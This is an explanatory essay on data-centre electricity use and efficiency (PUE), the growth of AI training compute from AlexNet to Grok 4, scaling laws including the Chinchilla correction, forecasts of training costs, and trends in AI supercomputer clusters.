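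A power failure or a severed cable can disable an entire site, however well its software handles the loss of individual servers. A company with two sites needs enough capacity at each to carry the whole load, so its total capacity must be twice what it normally uses. With five equal sites, it needs only 25% more than it normally uses for the other four to carry the load when one fails. Several large sites are therefore cheaper to protect than one or two enormous ones.

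The local electricity grid also limited the size of a site. Some of the largest data centres of the 2010s needed more than 100 megawatts, which *How much energy do data centers really use?* (Masanet and Lei, 2020) compares to the demand of about 80,000 US households. The Dalles, by comparison, has about 15,000 inhabitants. Even a small town next to a power station may lack the substations and lines to deliver that much electricity to one customer. Each new site needed its own agreement with a utility, but starting several sites at once was easier for a company than waiting for one very large connection.

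### How operators reduced the overhead

PUE, the ratio of total power to IT power, became the standard measure of overhead in the second half of the 2000s. A typical data centre then had a PUE of about 2, so cooling and electrical losses used as much power as the computers. In a 2009 presentation to USENIX, a computing association, Amazon engineer James Hamilton broke down the power use of a better facility, with a PUE of 1.7. Servers and other IT equipment received 59% of the electricity, cooling took 33%, and power distribution lost 8%.

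Much of the cooling was wasteful. In many server rooms, hot air leaving one machine mixed with the cold air meant for the next, so operators had to overcool the whole room. Walls or curtains between the hot and cold sides of the racks reduced the mixing. Operators could then supply warmer air and, in suitable weather, use outside air or evaporating water instead of refrigeration. More efficient transformers and backup power supplies reduced electrical losses.

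Average PUE fell slowly at first because companies kept using their old server rooms. In 2010, 61 data centres that reported figures to the US government's Energy Star programme had an average PUE of 1.92, with a range of 1.36 to 3.6. The average was 1.83 in a 2011 survey by the Uptime Institute, an advisory body for data-centre operators. Koomey used both figures but warned that operators with poor results were less likely to take part, so the true average may have been higher. Some new sites built by internet companies already had a PUE below 1.1.

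PUE can also be a misleading measure of progress. Suppose a site uses 10 megawatts for computing and 2 for overhead, for a PUE of 1.2. If its owner installs servers that do the same work with 8 megawatts and the overhead stays at 2, total power falls from 12 megawatts to 10, but PUE rises to 1.25.

### The 2007 forecast and what happened

The growth of US data centres led Congress to ask the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to study their electricity use. Brown and colleagues, who wrote the study, counted servers, disk drives and network ports, multiplied each count by the equipment's typical consumption, and added the overhead. They estimated that US data centres used 61 terawatt-hours in 2006, which was 1.5% of national consumption and more than twice as much as they used in 2000.

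If efficiency continued to improve at its recent pace, consumption was projected to exceed 100 terawatt-hours in 2011, and peak demand to rise from 7 gigawatts to 12. Running existing equipment better was estimated to lower 2011 consumption by more than 20%, adopting the practices of the best facilities by up to 45%, and using the most efficient technology available by up to 55%.

Koomey's 2011 study showed that growth in data centres' electricity use had slowed. He estimated that US data centres used 67 to 86 terawatt-hours in 2010. The midpoint was 36% above the 2005 level, whereas consumption had doubled between 2000 and 2005. He put worldwide use at 203 to 272 terawatt-hours, with a midpoint 56% above the 2005 level. The ranges are wide mainly because it was unclear whether the average server had continued to use more electricity each year.

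The forecast's main error was overestimating the number of servers. In 2007 the market-research company IDC expected 15.4 million "volume" servers, the cheap standard type, to be in use in the United States in 2010, but the actual number was about 11.5 million. Koomey attributed the gap to the recession that followed the 2008 financial crisis and to virtualisation, software that lets one physical server run several separate systems.

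Koomey concluded that the smaller number of servers mattered more than the efficiency improvements described in the EPA report. The two explanations overlap because virtualisation improves efficiency by reducing the number of servers needed. Koomey did not separate the purchases that virtualisation made unnecessary from those that companies cancelled for lack of money. His count may also have missed some machines. Anecdotal reports suggested that 10–30% of the servers in many data centres used electricity without doing any useful work, often because nobody remembered they were there.

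Later research lowered the growth estimate further. A 2016 Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study, quoted in Koomey's *Surprise!*, estimated that electricity use by US data centres grew 24% from 2005 to 2010 but only 4% from 2010 to 2014, when it reached 70 terawatt-hours. The study projected 73 terawatt-hours for 2020, or just under 2% of US electricity. That forecast seems to have been accurate, since Koomey's *New report out today* gives a share of about 2% for that year.

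Counting equipment was better for estimating current electricity use than for predicting future use. The EPA projection started from a careful estimate for 2006 but relied on a sales forecast that the recession and virtualisation soon made obsolete.

### Six times the workload on nearly the same electricity

Counts of equipment appeared only every few years. To fill the gaps, some analysts scaled up old estimates of electricity use in proportion to internet traffic or investment in data centres. Internet traffic grew more than tenfold from 2010 to 2018, and estimates made this way indicated that the world's data centres might have doubled their electricity use since 2010.

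*Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues, 2020) found almost no growth in data centres' global electricity use. It rose from 194 terawatt-hours in 2010 to 205 in 2018, or 6%, according to a summary by co-author Koomey (2020), *Our article on changes in data center electricity use*. Over the same period, the number of compute instances (virtual machines running on physical servers) grew 6.5-fold. If each instance had still used as much electricity as in 2010, the 2018 total would have been about 1,260 terawatt-hours.

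The electricity used for servers, including their share of the overhead, is a product of four factors:

electricity = instances × servers per instance × electricity per server × PUE.

The number of physical servers rose by only 30%, so each instance needed about a fifth as many servers as before. According to a passage from the paper quoted by Simanaitis (2020), total server electricity use rose by 25%. The average server therefore used about 4% less electricity. PUE fell by 25%.

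| Factor | 2018 value relative to 2010 |
|---|---|
| Compute instances | 6.5 |
| Servers per instance | 0.20 |
| Electricity per server | 0.96 |
| PUE | 0.75 |
| Product: server electricity with overhead | 0.94 |

Servers and their overhead used about 6% less electricity in 2018 than in 2010. Storage used three times as much, while its capacity grew about 25-fold, and network equipment used modestly more. These increases outweighed the fall in server use, so data centres' total electricity use rose 6%.

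The largest saving came from running more instances on each server, and virtualisation made much of this possible. If a server draws 100 watts when idle and 200 at full load, five of them, each 10% busy, draw 550 watts. Moving all five workloads onto one server with virtualisation makes it 50% busy, and it draws 150 watts.

Better processors were the other main reason. Servers used about a quarter as much electricity per computation in 2018 as in 2010, so a 2018 machine could do far more work on almost the same power. The table already includes this gain in the smaller number of servers per instance, so multiplying by it again would count it twice. The move from companies' own server rooms to cloud and hyperscale sites added to both savings, because those sites kept their servers busier and had lower PUEs.

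The 6.5-fold growth in compute instances is an imprecise measure of growth in computation, because the amount of computation per instance can change over eight years. A company that splits one large program into ten small ones adds nine instances without necessarily doing more work, while an instance on a 2018 server may do much more work than one on a 2010 server. For the same reason, the fall of about 20% a year in energy per instance cannot be converted directly into energy per FLOP.

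Other researchers also disputed the electricity total. *How much energy do data centers use?* compares two estimates of global use in 2020, 196 terawatt-hours from Masanet's group and 400 from the researcher Ralph Hintemann. Its author had worked on a review of 258 estimates from 46 publications, which found only these two groups' global models credible. If Hintemann's figure is right, global use stayed flat only if the 2010 estimate was also about half the true value. The evidence for a plateau is stronger for the United States, where the Berkeley laboratory's separate count also found one, although several researchers worked on both studies.

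Lower PUE made a large difference in these years. With no improvement, the 2018 total would have been about 273 terawatt-hours, 41% above the 2010 level instead of 6%. But operators can make this saving only once. Total power is IT power plus overhead, so

PUE = 1 + overhead / IT power.

Power usage effectiveness (PUE), a data centre's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computers use, cannot fall below 1 because overhead cannot be negative. Lowering PUE from 2.0 to 1.1 cuts total electricity use by 45% for the same computing load. Eliminating the remaining overhead would cut what is left by only 9%. Even a fall from 2.0 to 1.0 would offset only one doubling of the computers' electricity use.

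After that, any further savings have to come from the computers and their software. Masanet's group calculated that known efficiency measures could offset roughly one more doubling of demand after 2018. Masanet and Lei warned that demand, particularly from AI, might grow faster than efficiency later in the 2020s, and data centres' share of US electricity use rose to about 4.4% in 2023.

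## 2012–2022: training runs grow faster than hardware

Companies designed the data centres of the early 2010s for web services and business software. In 2012 Quoc Le and colleagues at Google used the same kind of servers to train a neural network, a program made of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by adjustable parameters and adds up the results. Google's network had a billion parameters, and training it took three days on 1,000 servers with about 16,000 processor cores in total. The team trained it on ten million unlabelled images from YouTube videos, and one unit came to respond mainly to cats' faces.

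Later that year Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, trained a network called AlexNet on two graphics cards made for PC games. It had only 60 million parameters, but it won the ImageNet image-recognition contest. Its top five guesses included the correct label for about 85% of the test images, compared with 74% for the runner-up.

The two networks did different jobs, so comparing them is a poor test of the hardware. A fairer test came in 2013, when Adam Coates, Andrew Ng and colleagues trained a billion-parameter network similar to Google's in a couple of days on three machines with four graphics cards each.

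### Why graphics chips suit neural networks

A graphics chip calculates the colours of millions of pixels by running the same short program for each of them. Its designers therefore fill it with small arithmetic units that carry out the same instruction simultaneously. An ordinary processor must run programs in which each step may depend on the last, so its designers devote much of its area to predicting the next instruction and storing recently used data on the chip.

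Graphics chips suit neural networks because they can do many independent calculations at once. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 units, like one in AlexNet, requires 16.8 million multiplications for each image, and none depends on the result of another. Fetching new numbers from memory for every operation would slow the chip down. Processing images in batches avoids this by turning the work of a layer into a multiplication of two matrices. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes about 2n³ operations on 2n² numbers, so the chip performs about n operations for each number it fetches.

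The GTX 580, the card that trained AlexNet, sold for about $500. It had 512 arithmetic units running at 1.54 gigahertz, and each could do one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle, for a peak of 1.58 × 10¹² FLOP/s. A good four-core PC processor of the time reached about 0.2 × 10¹² FLOP/s. The card's main weakness was that it had only 3 gigabytes of memory, so Krizhevsky's group had to split the network across two cards.

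OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* estimates AlexNet's training compute from the hardware and the training time. It assumes that two GPUs, each with a peak speed of 1.58 × 10¹² FLOP per second, ran at a third of that speed for 475,000 seconds, or between five and six days. The total is about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Counting the operations in the network gives almost the same answer.

AlexNet made graphics chips popular for machine learning, but other researchers had used them earlier. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2005 paper that explained the chips' value for this work, as well as image-recognition networks from 2006 and a network with 100 million parameters from 2009.

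### The dispute over the doubling time

The AlexNet estimate comes from OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez. They found that the training compute of the largest runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go that DeepMind presented in October 2017, used more than 300,000 times as much as AlexNet. Doubling every two years, as in Moore's law, would have produced only a sevenfold increase.

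Faster chips explain a small part of this growth. Xception, a Google image classifier, trained for 30 days on 60 cards, each with a peak of 8.5 × 10¹² FLOP/s. It used 30 times as many cards as AlexNet for 5.5 times as long, and each card was 5.4 times as fast, which together increased the computation about 880-fold. If Google had used two cards for five and a half days, as AlexNet did, the increase would have been 5.4-fold.

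Using many chips at once was difficult at first. In the standard method, each chip processes part of a batch of examples and calculates adjustments to the parameters, which the software then averages. Beyond a certain size, a larger batch barely improves the average. OpenAI reports that most large training runs from 2012 to 2014 used one to eight graphics chips, and those of the next two years used 10 to 100. After that, researchers found ways to use larger batches and worked on problems that were easier to divide among chips. For example, AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself, and many games could run at the same time.

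These problems also made the compute used to train a single model a less precise measure. OpenAI's figures include a 2017 Google project that searched for good network designs and used 22 to 31 petaflop/s-days in total. That total covers 12,800 small networks, each of which took less computation than AlexNet.

Amodei and Hernandez based their trend on only 15 systems. They chose well-known systems that had used a lot of compute for their time and whose papers gave enough detail to estimate how much. They expected these estimates to be correct within a factor of two or three. In 2019 OpenAI added older systems and found a doubling time of about two years from 1959 to 2012. In 2021 Alex Lyzhov added seven newer systems and concluded that growth had almost stopped after 2018.

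Sevilla and colleagues collected data on 123 systems from 1952 to 2022. To be included, a system had to learn from data, have reported experimental results and improve on earlier systems. It also had to be notable, for example by having a paper with more than 1,000 citations, but the group used its own judgement for systems from 2020 onwards. The table compares the findings, with yearly growth calculated from the doubling times.

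| Analysis | Period | Systems | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2018) | 2012–2018 | 15 | 3.4 months | 11.5× |
| Lyzhov (2021) | 2018–2020 | 7 added to OpenAI's | over 2 years | under 1.4× |
| Sevilla and colleagues, all systems | 1952–2010 | 19 | 21.3 months | 1.5× |
| Sevilla and colleagues, regular-scale | 2010–2022 | 72 | 5.7 months | 4.3× |
| Sevilla and colleagues, large-scale | September 2015–2022 | 16 | 9.9 months | 2.3× |

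The break around 2010 is the most certain of these results. Starting the fast period in 2012 instead hardly changes the doubling times on either side. The earlier doubling time is less certain, with a 95% interval of 17 to 29 months, because it is based on only 19 systems over 58 years. That is too few to show whether growth paused for a decade or two, as Moravec's account of the machines available to AI projects between 1960 and 1990 might suggest.

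The disagreement about growth after 2012 comes mainly from the choice of period, not from the estimates for individual systems. Sevilla's group fitted a line to its own estimates for systems from AlexNet to AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, and found a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's figure. From AlphaZero to early 2022, the doubling time was 4.5 months. A single line through both periods gives 5.7 months, longer than for either period alone.

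This odd result comes from a drop between the two fitted lines. The first ends at about 10²¹ FLOP in December 2017, and the second starts at about 5 × 10¹⁹. Several exceptionally large systems near the end of the first period made the first line steeper, and many ordinary systems followed them. Developers hadn't cut their training runs to a twentieth of their former size.

Sevilla and colleagues prefer to treat the largest systems as a separate trend that began with AlphaGo in late 2015, when companies started spending far more than academic groups could. They first picked out these systems by eye, then chose a numerical threshold that reproduced the selection. Other thresholds change the doubling time only slightly, from about 10 months to just under 12, but the group says it is "not confident" in the distinction. AlphaGo Zero and its close relative AlphaGo Master have a large influence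 on the results. Leaving them out of the record-setting systems from 2016 onwards gives a doubling time of 7.5 months and a much better fit.

OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time therefore fairly described a short period that happened to end with an outlier, AlphaGo Zero. Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describe the trend as continuing more or less uninterrupted until GPT-3 in 2020. But by their own figures, GPT-3 used about 600,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, which is a doubling every 4.8 months over 92 months. The near-standstill Lyzhov reported also depends on AlphaGo Zero, because any series that starts with an exceptionally large run will seem to grow slowly for a while.

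### Scaling laws

Until about 2020, developers had little idea what a much larger training run would achieve. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI found that a model's error varied regularly with its size, data and compute. They trained language models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and measured their loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of e⁻², or about 14%.

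The loss fell along a power law. When the developer divides compute well between the model's size and its data,

loss = (C₀ / C)^0.050,

where C is the training compute and C₀ a fitted constant. Ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.050, or 0.89, so it falls by 11%. Another tenfold increase lowers it by a further 11%. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude, with no sign of levelling off.

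The scaling law let a company predict the result of a large run from small, inexpensive ones and decide in advance whether the improvement was worth the price. Each 11% reduction in loss takes ten times as much computing as the one before, which could have been an argument against larger runs. But the law also suggested that a developer could make a better language model without a new idea. Loss does not directly measure what a model can do for a buyer, but language models could perform many tasks, so one expensive run might serve many products.

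OpenAI tested this reasoning with GPT-3. The model had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any previous language model of the same kind, and its training used about 3,640 petaflop/s-days, or 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP. According to the GPT-3 paper, the loss stayed close to the power law for two orders of magnitude beyond Kaplan's experiments. The model could also translate, answer questions and write simple programs after seeing a few examples in its input, although OpenAI had trained it only to predict text.

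Lohn and Musser calculate that the training would have cost at least $1.65 million on Google's chips if the chips had run at full speed throughout, and they consider an outside estimate of $4.6 million more realistic. At 32-bit precision, Nvidia's A100 of 2020 delivered only 5% more FLOP/s per dollar than the V100 of 2017. Most of the improvement in performance per dollar came from using fewer bits per number, which developers can do only until the model's results get worse.

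Even at this price, developers could afford few mistakes. After training GPT-3, OpenAI discovered that a software bug had left some test questions in the training data, but repeating the run would have cost too much.

### The Chinchilla correction

Kaplan and colleagues also calculated how to divide a growing compute budget, C, between parameters and data. They found that the best number of parameters grows in proportion to C^0.73. Since compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, the number of tokens grows in proportion to C^0.27. By this rule, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.4 times as large and train it on only 1.9 times as much text. OpenAI followed this advice with GPT-3, training it on only 1.7 tokens per parameter.

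Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and reached a different answer. They used three methods, one of which was to fit the formula

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty. The second term is the extra loss from a limited model, and the third is the extra loss from limited data. The group concluded that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate, so ten times the compute should go into a model 3.2 times as large, trained on 3.2 times as much text. At the budgets of the time, this meant about 20 tokens per parameter.

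With D = 20N, training compute C is 6 × N × 20N, or 120N², so the best number of parameters is the square root of C/120. For GPT-3's compute budget, this gives 51 billion parameters and about a trillion tokens. The table compares three ways of dividing that budget between parameters and tokens. It uses the constants E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366, from a 2024 reanalysis of Hoffmann's data by Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI, who found errors in the original fit but confirmed the 20-to-1 rule. GPT-3 was trained on different text, so the losses are illustrative.

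| Split of 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP | Parameters | Tokens | Extra loss from limited size | Extra loss from limited data | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in GPT-3 | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 0.059 | 0.132 | 2.009 |
| 20 tokens per parameter | 51 billion | 1.0 trillion | 0.091 | 0.084 | 1.992 |
| Small model, more text | 10 billion | 5.25 trillion | 0.160 | 0.046 | 2.024 |

These small differences in loss matter because extra compute reduces loss only slightly at this scale. By the same formula, a developer using the 20-to-1 split could have matched GPT-3's loss with about 40% less compute.

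DeepMind tested the rule by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much compute as training the company's earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla answered 67.5% of the questions correctly on a broad test of knowledge, compared with 60% for Gopher.

Hoffmann's group attributed Kaplan's result to the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it towards the end of a run, but Kaplan's group had used the same schedule for runs of different lengths. Tomer Porian and colleagues (2024) later reproduced both results and found other causes more important, including how each group had counted the operations in the network's last layer. Small experiments had made GPT-3's loss predictable, but these details were enough to distort the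 advice on how to allocate computing capacity.

The 20-to-1 rule minimises the computation needed for training, without accounting for inference. In the table, the 10-billion-parameter model has almost the same loss as the GPT-3 split but needs about a seventeenth of the computation for each token it produces. A developer who expects heavy use will therefore train a smaller model on more text. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was trained on 39 tokens per parameter, and Qwen3-8B on 4,500.

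The correction gave developers another reason to increase compute. Under Kaplan's rule, GPT-3's successors could have grown mainly by adding parameters, but under Hoffmann's, a model with ten times as many parameters also needs ten times as much training text, and so 100 times the compute.

### When would cost end the trend?

If training compute grows much faster than chips improve, spending must eventually reach a limit. In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) calculated when that would happen. He used a doubling time of 3.5 months, or tenfold growth in slightly less than a year. This figure came from the first version of OpenAI's analysis and is quoted in AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results*. Hardware costs per operation were falling tenfold every 4 to 12 years, so Carey estimated that the cost of the largest run would rise tenfold every 1.1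 to 1.4 years.

Carey estimated that AlphaGo Zero cost about $10 million, including preliminary experiments. He assumed that a company could spend up to $20 billion on one experiment, roughly the annual research budget of Amazon or Google, and that the US government could spend $200 billion, or 1% of GDP. Companies would reach their limit in 3.5 to 4.5 years and the government in 5 to 6. Special-purpose chips that made computing a thousand times cheaper would add three or four years. On these assumptions, the trend would have to end by 2028.

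He makes a small arithmetic error, treating 0.97, the number of years a tenfold increase takes, as the number of tenfold increases per year. With the error corrected, costs rise tenfold every 1.05 to 1.3 years, and the limits come a few months sooner.

The trend slowed almost as soon as OpenAI had described it, long before costs approached Carey's limits. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months after AlphaGo Zero, the largest run by July 2025, when Grok 4 came out, would have taken about 3 × 10³¹ FLOP. Grok 4's run, the largest known, took about 5 × 10²⁶, more than 50,000 times less. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour and runs at 40% of its 16-bit peak, Grok 4's run would cost about $700 million. Carey's dates were upper bounds, so the outcome is consistent with them. In 2018, Greg Brockman of OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that he expected the trend to last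 another five years on existing hardware technology, but it did not.

Lohn and Musser made a similar projection of training costs in January 2022, assuming a price of about $450 per petaflop/s-day and extending the 3.4-month doubling trend. A single run would cost as much as the National Ignition Facility, a $3.5 billion laser laboratory, in October 2022, and more than the Apollo programme's peak annual budget (about $450 billion at the same share of today's GDP) in October 2024. In June 2026 it would exceed the GDP of the United States. If compute per dollar doubled every two years, that date would move only to May 2027.

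The supply of chips would end the trend at about the same time. By the end of 2025, a training run that kept to the trend would need every AI chip in the world's cloud data centres for three years. Lohn and Musser's figure of 35 million new chips a year was probably much too high, as they acknowledged, but a tenfold error would shift the date by only a year.

They concluded that the trend would break within two or three years and might have broken already, since GPT-3 had used 3,640 petaflop/s-days when the trend implied about 20,000. They also expected developers to rely more on better algorithms and specialised applications as growth in compute slowed. Growth did slow, from 11.5-fold a year to about fivefold for leading language models since 2020, according to Epoch AI, but it was still fast enough for larger runs to remain central to developers' plans. Compute doubled every 5.8 months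 between GPT-3 and Grok 4, almost exactly the rate that Sevilla and colleagues had found for regular-scale systems.

Lohn and Musser's estimate for a future GPT-4 shows how much the Chinchilla correction mattered. They used Kaplan's equations to calculate that a model with 17.5 trillion parameters, a hundred times as many as GPT-3, would need at least 450,000 petaflop/s-days, or 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The same model would need more than 900 times as much compute at Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter. Meta later used almost exactly 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train the much smaller Llama 3.1 405B.

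Once spending on the largest training run grows no faster than the economy, its compute can grow only as fast as economic growth and improvements in compute per dollar allow. According to Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends*, compute would then double more slowly than it did before deep learning, when it doubled about every 20 months. For example, if compute per dollar doubles every 2.5 years and the economy grows by 3% a year, training compute doubles every 27 months.

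Cotra (2020) built such a limit into her model in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a draft report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. She tried to estimate when developers could afford enough compute to train "transformative" AI, which would change the economy as profoundly as the industrial revolution did. In 2020 she guessed that the largest unpublished run already cost $2–8 million. She expected the figure to reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's GDP.

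At the 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar that Cotra assumed for 2025, $1 billion would buy 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Grok 4's total was only a quarter higher. If the $700 million estimate above is about right, spending was somewhat lower than she expected and each dollar bought more computation, so her two moderate errors partly cancelled out. Even so, her forecast was good, given that spending rose more than a hundredfold.

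Later forecasters had more information than Cotra but did worse. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute compared Cotra's inputs with predictions made in a 2022 tournament by 169 people, including 80 forecasters with strong records. The participants expected less spending than Cotra did, and by 2023 new cost estimates had already shown some of their predictions for the end of 2024 to be inaccurate.

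Cotra's best-known forecast, a median date of 2050 for transformative AI, has held up less well than her spending forecast. She moved the date to 2040 in 2022, and the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2026) describes a date in the 2050s as no longer plausible, though it credits her with foreseeing the AI boom. The date depended on spending, how much compute such a system would need, and how fast algorithms would improve. She had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main component of her model.

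Cotra forecast that growth in training compute would slow after 2025 to about 1.9-fold a year, and it is too early to judge whether she was right. A year after Grok 4's release, no known training run had used more compute, but developers now disclose so little about their largest runs that a larger one may have gone unnoticed.

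## 2022–2025: clusters built for AI

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 70 times as much training compute as GPT-3. OpenAI has not disclosed the hardware, but Epoch AI estimates that the run used 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP over 95 days, an average of 2.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Nvidia's A100, the leading AI chip of the time, has a 16-bit peak of 3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The run would have needed about 20,000 A100s at 40% utilisation, or about 27,000 at 30%. This calculation can't confirm Epoch AI's estimate, which was itself based on second-hand reports about the hardware.

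Other developers soon had clusters of similar size with faster chips. In 2024 Meta had one with 24,576 H100s, each about three times as fast as an A100. Epoch AI estimates, partly from satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 that year on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s. By March 2025 Colossus, the first Memphis site of Elon Musk's xAI (now SpaceXAI), had 200,000 chips. About 150,000 were H100s and the rest were H200s, which have more memory.

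### A survey of 500 AI supercomputers

Few of these clusters appear in the TOP500, so *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) compiles a separate record. It defines an AI supercomputer as a system of AI chips on one campus that, when it started operating, had at least 1% of the performance of the leading system at the time. A fixed threshold would have either excluded nearly every system in 2019 or included thousands of small ones in 2025.

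The group searched Google for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" and "H100 cluster", covering January 2019 to March 2025 in 12-day steps. A language model, GPT-4o, extracted names and chip counts from more than 20,000 web pages, and the group checked the resulting 2,500 or so possible systems by hand. They also added machines from the TOP500, calculating AI chip counts from the number of processor cores, and two analysts searched Chinese-language sources. The dataset has about 500 systems from 2019 to 2025, along with older ones. After removing planned systems, probable duplicates and doubtful cases, the group used 470 systems of all ages to study ownership and location. They calculated growth rates from the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they began operating.

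| Top-ten AI supercomputers, 2019–2025 | Growth per year | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed at 16 bits | 2.5× | 2.4–2.7× |
| Number of chips | 1.6× | 1.5–1.8× |
| Speed per chip | 1.6× | 1.5–1.7× |
| Power, including cooling | 2.0× | 1.6–2.2× |
| Hardware cost, after inflation | 1.9× | 1.8–2.1× |
| Speed per watt | 1.34× | 1.25–1.43× |

More chips and better chips contributed equally to the growth in the leading systems' speed. Their chips improved faster than the average AI chip, whose 16-bit speed grew 1.38-fold a year, because the systems' owners bought each new generation early. Better chips also accounted for nearly all of the gain in speed per watt. Cooling and power supply were already so efficient that improving them saved less than 5% a year.

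Most of the power and cost figures are estimates. The group estimated power by multiplying the chips' rated power by 2.03, to account for other computing equipment, and then by the PUE. For Colossus, this gives 200,000 × 700 watts × 2.03 × 1.10, or about 313 megawatts. The group estimated cost by multiplying the price of the chips by 1.64 for the servers around them and by 1.23 for the network, then subtracting a 15% bulk discount. Colossus's estimated cost of $7 billion therefore implies a price of about $20,000 per chip. The cost estimates exclude the building, and the group expects them to be within a factor of three of the true figure 90% of the time.

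The growth rate of 2.5 applies to the top ten as a group. The fastest system improved much less regularly, as the list of leaders shows.

| Date | Fastest known AI supercomputer | Peak speed at 16 bits (10¹⁸ FLOP/s) | Chips | Power | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | Summit (US government) | 3.5 | 28,000 | 13 MW | $200 million |
| June 2021 | Sunway OceanLight (China) | 6.0 | 108,000 | unknown | unknown |
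| June 2022 | Frontier (US government) | 14.4 | 38,000 | 40 MW | $600 million |
| June 2024 | Meta GenAI 2024a | 24.3 | 25,000 | 40 MW | $900 million |
| March 2025 | Colossus (xAI) | 198 | 200,000 | 300 MW | $7 billion |

The record rose sevenfold in the five years to June 2024, then eightfold in nine months. From Summit to Colossus it grew about 2.0-fold a year, not 2.5-fold, because Summit was unusually large for its time. Pilz and colleagues found several other systems from 2017 and 2018 well above their trend line. They left these out because their data for those years were too sparse, and acknowledge that including them would probably have lowered the estimated growth in chip numbers. The 2.5-fold rate is therefore a good measure of how quickly companies overtook government laboratories, but a less certain guide to growth in the largest concentration of chips.

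The group extended its trends from Colossus to June 2030, when the leading system would have two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts of power. The researchers expected power to be the hardest of these to obtain in one place. The same growth rates give about 920,000 H100-equivalents and 950 megawatts for November 2026. Colossus 2 exceeds the projected computing capacity, with 1.5 million H100-equivalents, on about the projected power.

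### Who owned the systems, and where

The dataset contains 10–20% of the world's AI computing capacity, and its coverage is uneven. It includes 20–37% of the H100s and H200s Nvidia had made by the end of 2024, but less than 4% of Google's TPUs. Cloud companies that rent out Nvidia chips have a reason to advertise their clusters, whereas Google used its TPUs in its own data centres. The dataset covers about 43% of Meta's H100s and none of Apple's.

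Systems missing from the dataset affect the measured growth in total capacity more than they affect the record for the largest system. The market-research company IDC estimated that China's 16-bit computing capacity grew 1.7-fold in 2024. In the dataset it grew 3.5-fold, because coverage of China rose from 10% to 20% that year. Companies often publicise their very large clusters, so the top of the ranking is probably more complete. But Pilz's group found a matching system for only about half of the 25 largest training runs.

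The share of computing capacity that companies own is less sensitive to these gaps. It rose from about 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, while the share of governments and universities fell from about 60% to 15%, with the remainder belonging to joint projects. Since public bodies announce their machines more reliably than companies do, the actual shift may have been larger. The leading company systems grew 2.7-fold a year and the leading public ones 1.9-fold. El Capitan, the largest public system, has 22% of Colossus's 16-bit speed and cost about $600 million, less than a tenth of what Colossus cost. A government laboratory usually builds one or two such machines for research, while a large technology company builds dozens and can pay for them by selling AI services.

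In March 2025, the United States had about 75% of the capacity in the dataset and China had about 15%. China's share appears to have reached 40% in early 2022, although the researchers suspect that gaps in their data may have caused this peak. Coverage of the two countries is similar, so the American lead is probably real, but its size depends on the measure. At 16-bit precision, the United States had nearly five times China's capacity. In H100-equivalents, which the researchers calculated using the lowest precision each chip supports, it had nearly eight times as much. The two ratios would differ in this way if many Chinese systems used chips that run no faster at 8 bits than at 16.

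Customers can rent a system from abroad, so its location does not determine who uses it. University researchers can rent chips too, but most cannot afford more than a few thousand at a time, even for a short period.

### How training compute grew faster than clusters

The leading clusters grew 2.5-fold a year, while training compute for leading language models grew about fivefold a year. Epoch AI starts its trend in 2020 because language models had previously used less compute than the largest game-playing systems and grew faster while they caught up. Since 2020, training compute for the five largest language models at any given time has risen about 10,000-fold. The table lists some of the largest training runs for which Epoch AI has both total compute and duration, and the last column divides total compute by duration.

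| Model | Published | Training compute (FLOP) | Days | Average speed (10¹⁸ FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 15 | 0.24 |
| PaLM (Google) | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 64 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 95 | 2.6 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google) | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 100 | 5.8 |
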